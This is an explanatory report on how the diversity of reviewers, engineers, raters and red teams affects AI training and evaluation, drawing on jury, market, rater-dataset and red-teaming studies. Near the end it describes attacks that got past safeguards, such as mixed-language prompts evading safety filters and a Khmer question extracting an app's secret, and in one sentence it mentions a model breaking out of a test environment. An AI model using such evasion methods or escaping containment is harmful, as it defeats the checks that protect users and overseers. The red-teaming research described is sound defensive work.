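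Later experiments limit how far the result applies. In *Jurors' cognitive depletion and performance during jury deliberation*, Peter-Hagene (2019) varied the defendant's race. Mixed juries discussed more facts than all-White ones when the defendant was Black, but the difference wasn't significant when the defendant was White. If the benefit comes from White jurors' concern about prejudice, it may be weaker for subjects unrelated to race, such as whether a model can write malware.

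The psychologist Amanda Bergold and her colleague Margaret Kovera gave 433 people either a strong or a weak case against a defendant. Mixed juries analysed the evidence at a more advanced level. Both mixed and uniform juries could tell a strong case from a weak one, and mixed juries were no better at it. In a second study, with 329 students, they used Monopoly money to make some participants feel temporarily richer and more powerful. Groups that mixed the "rich" and the "poor" also reasoned more thoroughly. The money gave nobody any relevant knowledge, so the presence of people who seem different may be enough to make a group take more care.

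A group's racial mix can also change its members' opinions without changing its decision. *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment that randomly assigned 2,694 people to 449 mock juries, which had to agree on how severely to punish a company. Jurors of colour tended to want harsher punishments. After the first discussion, jurors of all races privately favoured harsher punishments if their jury had more jurors of colour, but those juries' verdicts were no harsher.

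*Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions*, a Journal of Politics Blog post by the same researchers, gives part of the reason. Any juror whose opinion was far from the rest had trouble moving the verdict, but the disadvantage was about 50% larger for jurors of colour than for White jurors with equally unusual views. *Minds, Not Votes* (2026), an informal reanalysis, reproduced the published tables and found that the original calculation had treated members of the same jury as independent. Correcting this removed one of the finer differences in private opinion between juries with different numbers of White members, but the broader effect remained.

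### Traders and price bubbles

The better-decisions argument depends on whether people's errors are correlated, and *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* (Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2014) reports one of the few experiments to measure this. Participants traded imaginary stocks for real money in small markets in Southeast Asia and the United States. There were 180 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Ethnic Diversity Deflates Market Bubbles*.

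All the traders had enough information to work out what each stock was worth. They could see one another before trading began, but during trading they saw only anonymous offers and prices on a screen. In uniform markets, every trader came from the area's largest ethnic group, while mixed markets had at least one trader from a minority.

Prices matched the stocks' true values 58% better in the mixed markets. Traders in both kinds of market had been equally accurate in an individual test beforehand, so the difference arose during trading. In uniform markets, traders were more likely to accept overpriced offers, their errors were more closely correlated, and prices fell further when bubbles burst. Levine and colleagues conclude that people put too much trust in the judgement of others from their own ethnic group, and that being in a mixed market made them check prices for themselves.

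In *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, the finance professor J. R. Varma finds the theory persuasive but not the experiment. None of the uniform markets consisted entirely of minority traders, so the design can't separate the effect of mixing ethnicities from the effect of having a minority trader present.

Levine and colleagues got similar results at both of their sites, but their sample was small and the field has a poor record of replication. *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate* (Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2024) retested claims from four other prominent studies, using 166 markets and 1,544 participants. Only three of the 14 originally significant results replicated, and the average effect was 2.9% of its original size. One claim that failed to replicate, as FORRT's *Thar SHE Blows* records in a public database of replications, was that markets with more women have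 smaller bubbles. The finding on ethnicity needs a retest on the same scale before anyone relies on the 58% figure.

### Outsiders and dissenters

In 2009, the management researchers Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale tested a much milder difference: membership in different American student fraternities and sororities. Each student studied the clues to a murder mystery alone. Three members of the same fraternity or sorority then began to discuss the mystery, and after five minutes a fourth student joined them, either from their own house or from another.

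Groups with an outsider named the right suspect 60% of the time, compared with 29% for groups with an insider. The researchers traced the gain to the original members, not to better ideas from the outsiders. Members who agreed with the outsider and disagreed with their friends felt uncomfortable, and worked harder to resolve the disagreement.

The more successful groups were also less confident and thought their discussions had gone less well, so teams' own accounts of how well they work may be unreliable. Similarly, in the meta-analysis by Wallrich and colleagues, demographically mixed teams did slightly better on objective measures than in people's ratings.

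If disagreement helps, a company might try to create it by asking someone to play devil's advocate and argue against the group's favourite option. In 2002, the psychologist Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues compared this with real disagreement. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members already favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Half of the groups also used a devil's advocate.

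Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already believe. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly because it made the group less confident. A devil's advocate is easier to dismiss because everyone knows that they may agree with the majority.

In 2006, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement also improves the final decision. They asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the members had to combine it to identify the best candidate. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

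Groups that initially agreed on the wrong candidate hardly ever chose the right one. Groups that initially disagreed succeeded significantly more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong, and did best when one member already favoured the right candidate. Of the experiments here, these two give the clearest support for including people with different views. They did not test demographic diversity, because the researchers formed the groups based on members' opinions.

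### Are some groups more intelligent than others?

In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues tested whether groups, like individuals, have a general ability that shows up across many kinds of task. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as brainstorming, solving puzzles and making moral judgements. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for more than 40% of the variation in their scores.

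Members' average intelligence predicted this factor only weakly. Groups scored higher if their members spoke for more equal shares of the turns, were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and included more women. Groups with more women scored higher largely because women did better on the photograph test.

Other researchers disputed both parts of the finding. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data from this and later studies and found little support for a single general factor. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three new experiments in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Neither the share of women nor equal turn-taking had the effect in those experiments that Woolley's team found.

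Christoph Riedl led a 2021 reply, co-written by Woolley, that pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups. The general factor appeared again, and how well members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The sample was far larger than the critics', but much of the data came from the original researchers and their collaborators. A laboratory that wants good evaluators has a stronger case for selecting on ability and letting everyone speak than for expecting a given number of women to raise the group's intelligence.

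### Conditions for a benefit, and what model review is like

*Synergy from diversity* (2020) argues that leaders often expect a diverse workforce to perform better automatically, when in practice better performance takes effort. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* lists conditions that researchers think make diversity more likely to help, including a complex task, competent members, fairly equal relationships and no faultlines.

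The evidence that task complexity affects whether diversity helps is modest but comes from several sources. Besides the results on research teams, *Composition considerations for fluid teams* cites a meta-analysis in which mixed-gender teams did better on difficult tasks and single-gender teams did better on simple ones, where everybody already knows what to do and a team gains little from variety.

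The hidden-profile experiments show most directly why members have to share what they know. If a biologist on a committee has seen a worrying result and doesn't mention it, her expertise adds nothing to the decision.

People will probably share such things only if they can disagree without being punished, but there is little evidence from real teams. Wallrich and colleagues planned to test whether it matters that members feel safe to speak up and that authority is spread across the team, but too few studies reported either. They looked at national culture instead, and found a more positive link between diversity and performance in countries where people are less accepting of large differences in power. This is weak support, because countries differ in many other ways.

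Disagreement can also do harm. According to *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, the earliest meta-analysis of team conflict found that even arguments about the task were associated with worse performance. This may be partly because teams argue more when a project is going badly. In Schulz-Hardt's experiments, by contrast, members had useful information to exchange and a right answer to find.

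An approval meeting for a frontier model often resembles a hidden profile task, in which each member holds different information. The security specialist may know that the model once broke out of a test environment, and the biologist that it corrected an expert's laboratory procedure. Each result might look tolerable alone, but together they would justify a delay. A panel that reads a finished safety report is more like a jury, because its members all have the same evidence and may never learn whether their verdict was right. The experiments suggest that a mixed panel of this kind would, at most, have a more thorough discussion.

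Red-teaming, in which evaluators try to make a model fail, benefits from many different ideas. The nearest evidence is the correlation of about 0.06 for creative work and for research and development, which is small but among the higher averages. The trading experiment is the least similar to reviewers' work, because reviewers don't compete for money. It is more relevant if reviewers see their colleagues' scores before giving their own, since they may then trust a mistaken score instead of checking it.

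The juries that decided on punishments for companies may be the closest comparison when advisers report to a single officer. An adviser with an unusual view could persuade several colleagues without changing the decision.

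## Engineers and raters: how the background of people who train a model shows in it

In an experiment with about 400 AI engineers, researchers found no sign that women or members of ethnic minorities wrote less biased code than their colleagues, although men and women tended to make different mistakes. Raters affect a model because it learns from their judgements of its answers. Those judgements vary somewhat with sex, ethnicity and politics, but raters who share a background also disagree with one another, often more than the groups differ from each other.

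### Engineers who worked alone

Biased software could come from biased programmers or from biased data. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) compared these explanations by asking every engineer in their study to write a program that predicts people's maths performance from the kind of details found in a job application. The programs made 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 people whose maths the OECD had already tested, so the researchers could check every prediction against a real score. They could also change just a person's sex in the data and see whether the prediction changed.

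Roughly four-fifths of the engineers were taking a machine-learning course at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. The rest were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average. Overall, 71% were men, 52% were East Asian, 28% White, 15% Indian and about 5% Black or Latino. Nearly a third of the students had already worked as software engineers at a well-known company, so they resembled a technology company's recruits more than most student samples do.

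The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received flawed training data, which *Biased Programmers?* (2020), an abstract for the same experiment, describes as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. The second received representative data. The third received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample. Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for good performance.

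Flawed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers putting in more effort and responding more strongly to the rewards. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given the paper didn't follow its advice and ended up with worse programs than engineers who had received only the reminder.

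Women, members of minorities and engineers who scored low on a psychological test of implicit bias about gender and careers wrote code that was no less biased than other engineers' code. The engineers' characteristics mattered only when predictions were combined. Prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly among men, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's worked better than averaging two men's.

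These findings are compatible. Suppose the flawed data lead every program to underrate women by 5 points, and each program also makes errors of its own that are typically 10 points. Averaging two programs cuts those errors to 8.7 points if they have a correlation of 0.5, and to 7.1 if they are unrelated. Either way, the average still underrates women by 5 points. A mixed pair of engineers can be more accurate than two men without being any fairer to women. (These numbers are invented. The conference paper reports that mixing the sexes helped, but not by how much.)

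VentureBeat had to correct an article on the result. Its original headline described White men as the worst at reducing AI bias, which the experiment didn't show.

The finding is also hard to apply to a frontier laboratory. Cowgill and colleagues could average the engineers' work because each had written a separate program. At a laboratory, hundreds of engineers build one model together, reading and reusing one another's code, so there are usually no separate results to average. The finding applies best to jobs that two people can do separately before comparing results, such as deciding which documents to filter out of the training data.

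### What engineers report about their teams

De Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 25 professionals at a company in Brazil and Portugal, who were far more confident that diversity reduces bias. One said their team had treated accessibility as a side issue, but having a deaf member led the team to rethink how people would interact with the product. Two others said that teams with both men and women had noticed where the software's logic treated men's experience as the default.

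*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026) lists six warning signs that practitioners associate with bias. The term "bias smells" comes from "code smells", which programmers use for patterns that hint at a deeper problem. The four technical signs are an oversimplified picture of where the product will be used, unbalanced data, inadequate metrics and improvised testing. The other two are ignorance of how individuals differ and a team of similar people.

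The two papers almost certainly report on the same people, so the second is probably not a separate study that confirms the first. The company, the four projects, the five weeks of interviews and the breakdown of the 25 participants by sex, role and ethnicity are all the same. The second paper does add some evidence that doesn't depend on memory, because a researcher also followed two of the company's online discussion groups and read test documents from one project.

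The account of a deaf colleague pointing out that a design assumed hearing users is specific and believable. But the interviews can't show how often colleagues catch such faults, whether tests with users would have revealed the same one, or whether the finished software was less biased. The participants volunteered, and the researchers sought out people from under-represented groups. People can also misjudge their own teams, as the students in the murder-mystery experiment did.

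The interviews and the experiment conflict less than they seem to. A deaf engineer knows things about deaf users that the product's design depends on, but an engineer learns very little from being a woman about which adults are missing from an OECD data set. The interviewees also talked to their teammates, whereas each engineer in the experiment worked alone and could correct only what they noticed themselves.

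### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

A rater's opinion reaches the model in several steps. The rater reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. This recorded choice is a preference label. The developer then uses many labels to train a reward model, a separate model that gives every answer a score. The usual method chooses the scores so that

probability that a rater prefers A = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)),

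where *d* is A's score minus B's. Equal scores imply that raters are evenly split. If 70% of them prefer A, *d* settles at about 0.85. Finally, the developer trains the main model to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model but relies on the same formula.

A minority's view can disappear at more than one of these steps. Suppose ten raters score two jokes from 1 to 5. Seven belong to one group and give joke A a 4 and joke B a 3. The other three belong to the group that joke A mocks, and they give joke A a 1 and joke B a 4.

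If the developer takes a majority vote, A wins by seven to three. The label then records only that A is better and omits the three objections.

If the developer keeps all ten choices, the reward model learns that opinion is split 70 to 30. It still gives joke A the higher score, and the last step magnifies the difference. In theory, training multiplies the odds that the model tells joke A rather than joke B by *e*^(*d*/*β*), where *d* is the difference between their scores and *β* is the strength of the penalty. If the two jokes were equally likely at the start and *β* is 1, the model ends up telling A 70% of the time, matching the raters' split. If *β* is 0.1, a common setting, the odds become about 4,800 to 1, and people in the minority get the joke they dislike almost every time. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment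 Reveals Trade-offs*, cite earlier work that calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse".

If the developer averages the scores instead, A gets 3.1 and B gets 3.3, so B wins. The three raters dislike A much more than the other seven like it, and only the scores record that. A developer who collects only choices between two answers has already decided that a mild preference among many people should outweigh a strong objection from a few, which is a question mathematics can't settle.

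A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can learn different preferences for groups whose prompts differ. For example, it could learn that people who write in Hindi prefer different jokes from people who write in English, but it cannot distinguish between two people who type the same words.

Hiring determines which groups have any vote in the ratings. An early example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a test that partly measured how far they agreed with its own researchers. Among those who answered a survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and nearly three-quarters were under 35. The pool was quite mixed in nationality, but the test favoured people who thought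 like the researchers. Most comparisons went to a single contractor, whose choice stood without a majority vote.

### How much a rater's background predicts

To find out how much the make-up of a rater pool matters, researchers have collected ratings along with details about the raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants talked to several chatbots about subjects they chose and scored the answers. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked people how harmful they found each of the AI-generated pictures in the DIVE data set. Ali and colleagues had people rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained models on the ratings.

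| Study | Raters | Material | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aroyo and colleagues (main set) | 104 in the US | 350 conversations, each rated by everyone | Sex, age, ethnicity |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 8,011 conversations with 21 models | Region, sex, age, ethnicity, religion |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 637 | 1,000 pictures and their prompts | 30 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity |
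| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 in the US and Germany | 1,761 answers | Sex, age, ethnicity, politics, country |

In one DICES conversation, a person suggests looking for the lynching tree, and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when they get back. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Most rating projects use only three to five people per item. A majority of a five-person panel would call the conversation unsafe about 25% of the time if all five were drawn from raters like the White ones, and about 84% of the time if all five were drawn from raters like the Black ones.

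Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) chose that conversation as an illustration in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, and most conversations show smaller gaps. The paper analyses over 100,000 ratings by 252 people, from DICES and its companion set of raters in India and the United States. A statistical model based only on which person rated which conversation accounted for 59% of the variation in the ratings. Adding the raters' demographics and the phase of the project raised this to 60%. A model using only demographics and phase accounted for 28%. Demographics alone must account for less, because the largest differences were between phases, which used partly different conversations.

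In this analysis, ethnicity and sex had clear effects in combination but not separately. By its estimates, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to raise a concern than White raters of either sex. A pool balanced by sex and by ethnic group could still miss these differences if all its South Asian raters were men.

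The researchers also removed 31 raters as unreliable. They looked for people who gave the same answer repeatedly, worked unusually fast or slowly, or disagreed unusually often with the other raters, and then inspected each case by hand. The inspection matters because an automatic rule against frequent disagreement would remove careful raters whose views are rare in the pool, along with careless ones.

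The average gaps in DIVE are small. If a man and a woman rate a picture, the probability that the woman finds it more harmful is 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Between a Black and a White rater it is 0.57, and between the youngest and oldest age groups it is 0.503. Agreement among all the raters was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so most of the disagreement has other causes. (Rastogi and colleagues favoured pictures that had already divided an earlier set of raters, which makes agreement look lower than it would be for ordinary pictures.)

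Small average differences between groups can still change which pictures a panel flags. The researchers simulated panels of five raters from one ethnic group and compared them with panels drawn from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 pictures in the "bias" category that the other panels passed, or about one in 17 of the category's 450 pictures. A developer who used only White raters would probably release some of them.

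The gaps narrowed when raters judged how harmful other people would find a picture. The figure for women and men fell from 0.55 to 0.52, and the figure for Black and White raters fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Raters may partly know what offends people unlike themselves. If so, a developer could recover a little of a missing group's view by asking raters how others would react, although their guesses can be wrong in ways that nobody in the pool would notice.

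Kirk and colleagues studied what happens when a particular group chooses the model that everyone has to use. They drew different panels from a sample of Americans roughly matched to the census, let each panel pick its favourite model, and measured how much the wider population liked the choice. Small panels served the population worse than large ones, and panels of 100 men served it worse than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 White people served the population as a whole better than representative panels did, but left non-White people worse off.

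Individuals also differed so much that almost any of the top ten models could come first, depending on which 100 people were on a random panel. Participants choosing among four models would pick even the most popular one less than half the time. A company with ten raters may therefore gain more by hiring another ninety than by balancing the backgrounds of the ten.

More recent work suggests that the effect of background depends on what raters are judging. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, concludes that demographics don't consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled social media posts about American elections. Their political ideology was moderately associated with whether they called a post speculation (0.27 on a scale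 from 0 to 1). Party affiliation had almost no association with whether they called a post a conspiracy theory (0.07), and satire labels showed no notable differences.

The influence of raters' demographics can also vary within the same type of task. For labels of sexism in tweets, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation to the tweets, which leaves at most 8% for the raters' demographics. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a weak demographic signal in the DICES ratings but a strong one in a larger set of ratings of toxic comments, where age mattered most. A developer can't safely assume either result for a new task, and would do better to run a small trial with a mixed pool of raters before deciding whom to hire.

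### Models trained on one group's ratings

Differences between raters matter only if they survive training. Ali and colleagues are useful here because they followed the ratings into the models.

Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages probably refer to odds, because they come from a statistical model of ordered categories. If a woman has an even chance of rating an answer above a given level of toxicity, 18% lower odds would give a man a 45% chance. No attribute affected every type of rating. Politics had no clear effect on ratings of toxicity, and age affected only ratings of helpfulness.

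The researchers then trained seven small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. The raters' backgrounds had a small effect on the models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored almost 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', as did models trained on White people's ratings compared with those trained on Black people's.

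These results don't show that one group's feedback is better. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring, and its scores may reflect some groups' ideas of emotional awareness more than others'. Human experts agreed with the scores 85% of the time, but this is evidence of accuracy only if the experts don't share the model's biases.

How the developers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. The next table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with no training.

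| What the developer does with several ratings of one answer | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keeps them all | 0.242 |
| Averages them | 0.229 |
| Takes the majority view | 0.158 |
| Keeps only the first | 0.146 |
| Keeps the answer only if all raters agree | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating was about 53% more effective than majority voting. That gap, 0.084, is more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains information about safety and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

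The amount of training data is a simpler explanation for part of this. Keeping all the ratings gives the model about three times as many examples to learn from, while requiring unanimity discards about six in seven answers. But quantity can't explain why averaging beats majority voting, because both leave one rating per answer. An average, unlike a majority vote, preserves some of the strength of an objection, as with the two jokes. Neither method records who objected, so the experiment is clearer evidence for recording how strongly people feel than for recruiting a particular mix of people.

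Results from small models and prompts about a single subject are limited evidence about a frontier model. Still, the result is cheap to act on, because a company that already pays three people to rate each answer can keep their individual ratings instead of reducing them to a vote, and it doesn't need to hire anyone to do so.

### Guidelines, skill and questions with right answers

Some developers would object that they want raters to apply a rule, such as flagging any answer that gives instructions for making a weapon, and not to give their opinions. If the rule is clear, two raters who disagree can't both be right, and better instructions will help more than a wider mix of people. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech data sets, accepts a single correct label for tasks of this kind, but finds that requiring one is counterproductive when the aim is to record the range of human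 judgement. More than half of the data sets it covers don't report who the raters were, so users can't check whether a mixed group agreed on the labels.

DICES offers some evidence that raters' skill matters. It compared the crowd's majority view of 350 conversations with the verdicts of in-house safety experts, who write the guidelines for such work. The two differed on 34% of the conversations, and in nearly all of these the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe. If the experts were right, a large and carefully balanced crowd missed about 100 unsafe conversations.

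However, the voting rule may be partly responsible, because a danger doesn't count under a majority vote even if 40% of the crowd spotted it.

DIVE suggests the opposite. Raters trained in safety policy called 24% of its pictures unsafe, and they often passed pictures in the bias category that the mixed pool considered harmful. They did better on sexual and violent images, which take less cultural knowledge to recognise. Rastogi and colleagues didn't have the trained raters' demographics, so they couldn't tell whether training or background caused the difference. Separating the two would require giving a uniform pool and a representative pool the same training and having both judge the same items.

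A representative pool of raters may not matter for questions with right answers. Most people can't tell whether a mathematical proof is valid or a chemical synthesis would work, however well they represent the population. *Beyond Consensus* cites a study in which untrained raters did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's text from human writing. Adding more untrained raters, whatever their background, would not help. For much of mathematics and programming, developers can check the final answer or run the code instead of using raters.

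The people in Kirk and colleagues' sample seem to see the same distinction. They largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. Their ratings of how important it was for a model to reflect their own values varied widely, with an average of 54.

Many requests mix the two kinds of question. Someone who asks how to tell their parents about a cancer diagnosis needs correct medical facts and an acceptable tone. An oncologist is the right rater for the facts, but has no special authority over how families in Lagos or Osaka talk about death. A developer could have specialists check the facts and a broad pool of raters judge the tone. This would also make disagreement within each group easier to interpret.

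### AI feedback and written principles

Since 2022, AI systems have taken over some of the raters' work. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, people write principles, a model picks whichever of two answers fits them better, and its choices become preference labels. In the original version, people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

AI feedback has not completely replaced human raters. Crowd workers still compared answers for Claude Mythos Preview, but outsiders don't know how many there were, so they can't estimate what share of the labels came from people rather than AI.

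The more a company relies on written principles, the more it matters who writes them and the less it matters who its raters are. One person was the main author of Claude's constitution and had more influence than any single rater ever had. Ali and colleagues criticise such methods for fixing the principles in advance, which bypasses human disagreement. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an experimental model.

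Wide consultation might produce agreement on principles more easily than on how to apply them. Kirk and colleagues asked each of their 1,500 participants to write instructions for an AI model, and factuality, professionalism and harmlessness came up often. Almost everyone can endorse "be harmless", but raters in DICES and DIVE disagreed about which answers and pictures were harmful. When a model is trained with a constitution, an AI judge has to make those decisions.

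There is little evidence so far that an AI judge would reproduce the full range of human views. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the preferences of 21 language models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small Google model, Gemma, to rate the DIVE pictures, and its ratings barely correlated with people's (0.02). Telling it to answer as a member of a particular group, such as South Asian women in their twenties, raised the correlation with that group's ratings to about 0.23, which is still weak. Larger models may do better, but a developer can find out only by comparing their ratings with those of people from the groups they are supposed to represent.

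## Evaluators and red teams: how their mix of expertise affects what they find

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025, contains the most specific published standard for the make-up of an evaluation team. It calls for expertise in the risk being tested and sets no demographic mix. Studies of red teams suggest that this approach works better for risks such as help with weapons than for risks such as harms that depend on language and culture.

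### What the EU code asks for

The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety and security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. Appendix 3.4, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. To test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, for example, a company would need people who can get the best performance out of the model and people who know laboratory biology.

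The appendix gives three indicative qualifications, and any one of them will do:

- a relevant doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

Teams also need enough time and access. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A virologist who can test only a version that refuses questions about viruses will learn little about how well the model could answer them.

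Appendix 3.5 also requires a company to use outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators must understand the risk they are testing for, have experience of testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. They should get adequate access, time and information, and the company may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

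Neither appendix mentions sex, ethnicity, nationality or language. That seems reasonable for three of the four risks in the code, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Whether a laboratory protocol works, for example, doesn't depend on who reads it. Language does matter for the fourth risk, harmful manipulation, because someone who doesn't speak Tamil can't judge how persuasive a model is in Tamil. A company could treat fluency as part of the required knowledge of the risk, but a doctorate in psychology would also meet the requirement.

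The standard is also fairly easy to meet. A team of nine machine-learning researchers and one biologist combines both kinds of knowledge, even if the biologist has little say in what the team tests.

### Who tests, and what companies disclose

Company staff do most of the testing, with help from government bodies and outside groups. Published accounts, such as the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describe the risks tested more fully than the testers. Even when an account names an outside organisation, readers can't tell from the name how many of its people worked on the model or what they had trained in, so they can't check whether a virologist took part in the biology tests.

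A red team can miss harms that its members know little about. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) warns that some harms may go unexamined if no prompts in red-teaming data sets reflect the experiences of LGBTQ+ people, young people or migrants. One remedy is to bring in experts from other disciplines. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing whether models cause psychological and social harm. Writing guidelines gives these experts some influence over the tests, but if they read the conversations themselves, they may notice things the guidelines don't cover.

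### When different testers find different faults

A red team has to provoke a fault and then recognise it, and a tester's background may matter for one of these tasks but not the other. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind experiment, measured both. In 8,360 conversations, 225 people tried to make a chatbot break its safety rules. When the aim was to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, members of that group made half of the attacks and outsiders made the other half. Different members and outsiders then judged the results.

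Members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule on hate speech in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Members more often objected to indirect references and to flattering stereotypes, but they were not significantly better than outsiders at getting the chatbot to break the rules. If a company can recruit only a few people from a group, it may gain more by asking them to judge conversations than to write attacks.

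Only 17% of these conversations had verdicts from both members and outsiders, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the conversations. The paper also gives the outsiders' combined rate as 39% in one place and 30% in another, and neither is consistent with a rate of 41% for each rule.

In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) looked for harms that Western testers might miss. They worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two parts of India, where 524 people submitted 26,139 examples of harmful output from image generators. The researchers compared these with examples from an earlier online contest, in which an estimated 57% of participants came from North America.

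The new testers reported problems that didn't fit the standard categories and that a tester from California might not have noticed. One asked for an image of Indian children greeting their elders with respect and got a child shaking hands rather than touching the elder's feet. Others objected to images of a Sikh man smoking at the Golden Temple, or of the goddess Saraswati holding a guitar instead of a veena.

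Many of the testers also mixed English with local languages, which exposed a weakness in safety filters. The researchers translated the mixed prompts into English and ran both versions through two filters. Of the prompts that one filter flagged in English, about 39% got past it in their original form. In one example, a prompt about a man serving raw pork counted as unsafe with the word "mosque" but safe with "masjid", which means the same thing.

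Only 83 prompts appeared in both collections, which the researchers take as a sign that nearly all of theirs were new. This is weak evidence, because even people with similar backgrounds would rarely write identical prompts. The new testers had also attended workshops, received regular feedback and been paid, so their nationality can't explain every difference from the online contest. More of the contest's prompts mentioned something specific to a culture (74%, compared with 58% of the new ones), although the new prompts covered a wider range of subjects. The unfamiliar harms and the failed filters are better evidence that local testers add something.

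Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has organised similar exercises for governments and companies to learn from. The first, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries. They began by deciding which biases mattered most in their own countries. The Indian team added caste to the list, and the South Korean team added physical appearance. In half a day they elicited 1,335 biased answers accepted by trained annotators, 69% of them in regional languages. IMDA notes that this share partly reflects which languages the testers spoke best.

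The second exercise had more than 80 participants from 14 countries, who tried to extract secret information from simulated apps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes an app that withstood 58 different techniques in English over more than an hour, but revealed its secret at once in Khmer when the tester asked whether it knew any special words. The case shows that an English-speaking team could test an app thoroughly and still miss a fault that a Khmer speaker would find with one question. However, a single case can't show how common such gaps are, and the tester may have learned something from the attempts in English. IMDA staff told the news site GovInsider, in *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, that many safety evaluations still focus on English.

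For faults like these, counting the languages a team can test in is more useful than counting its members' nationalities. A team with members from ten countries would still miss the Khmer fault if they all tested in English.

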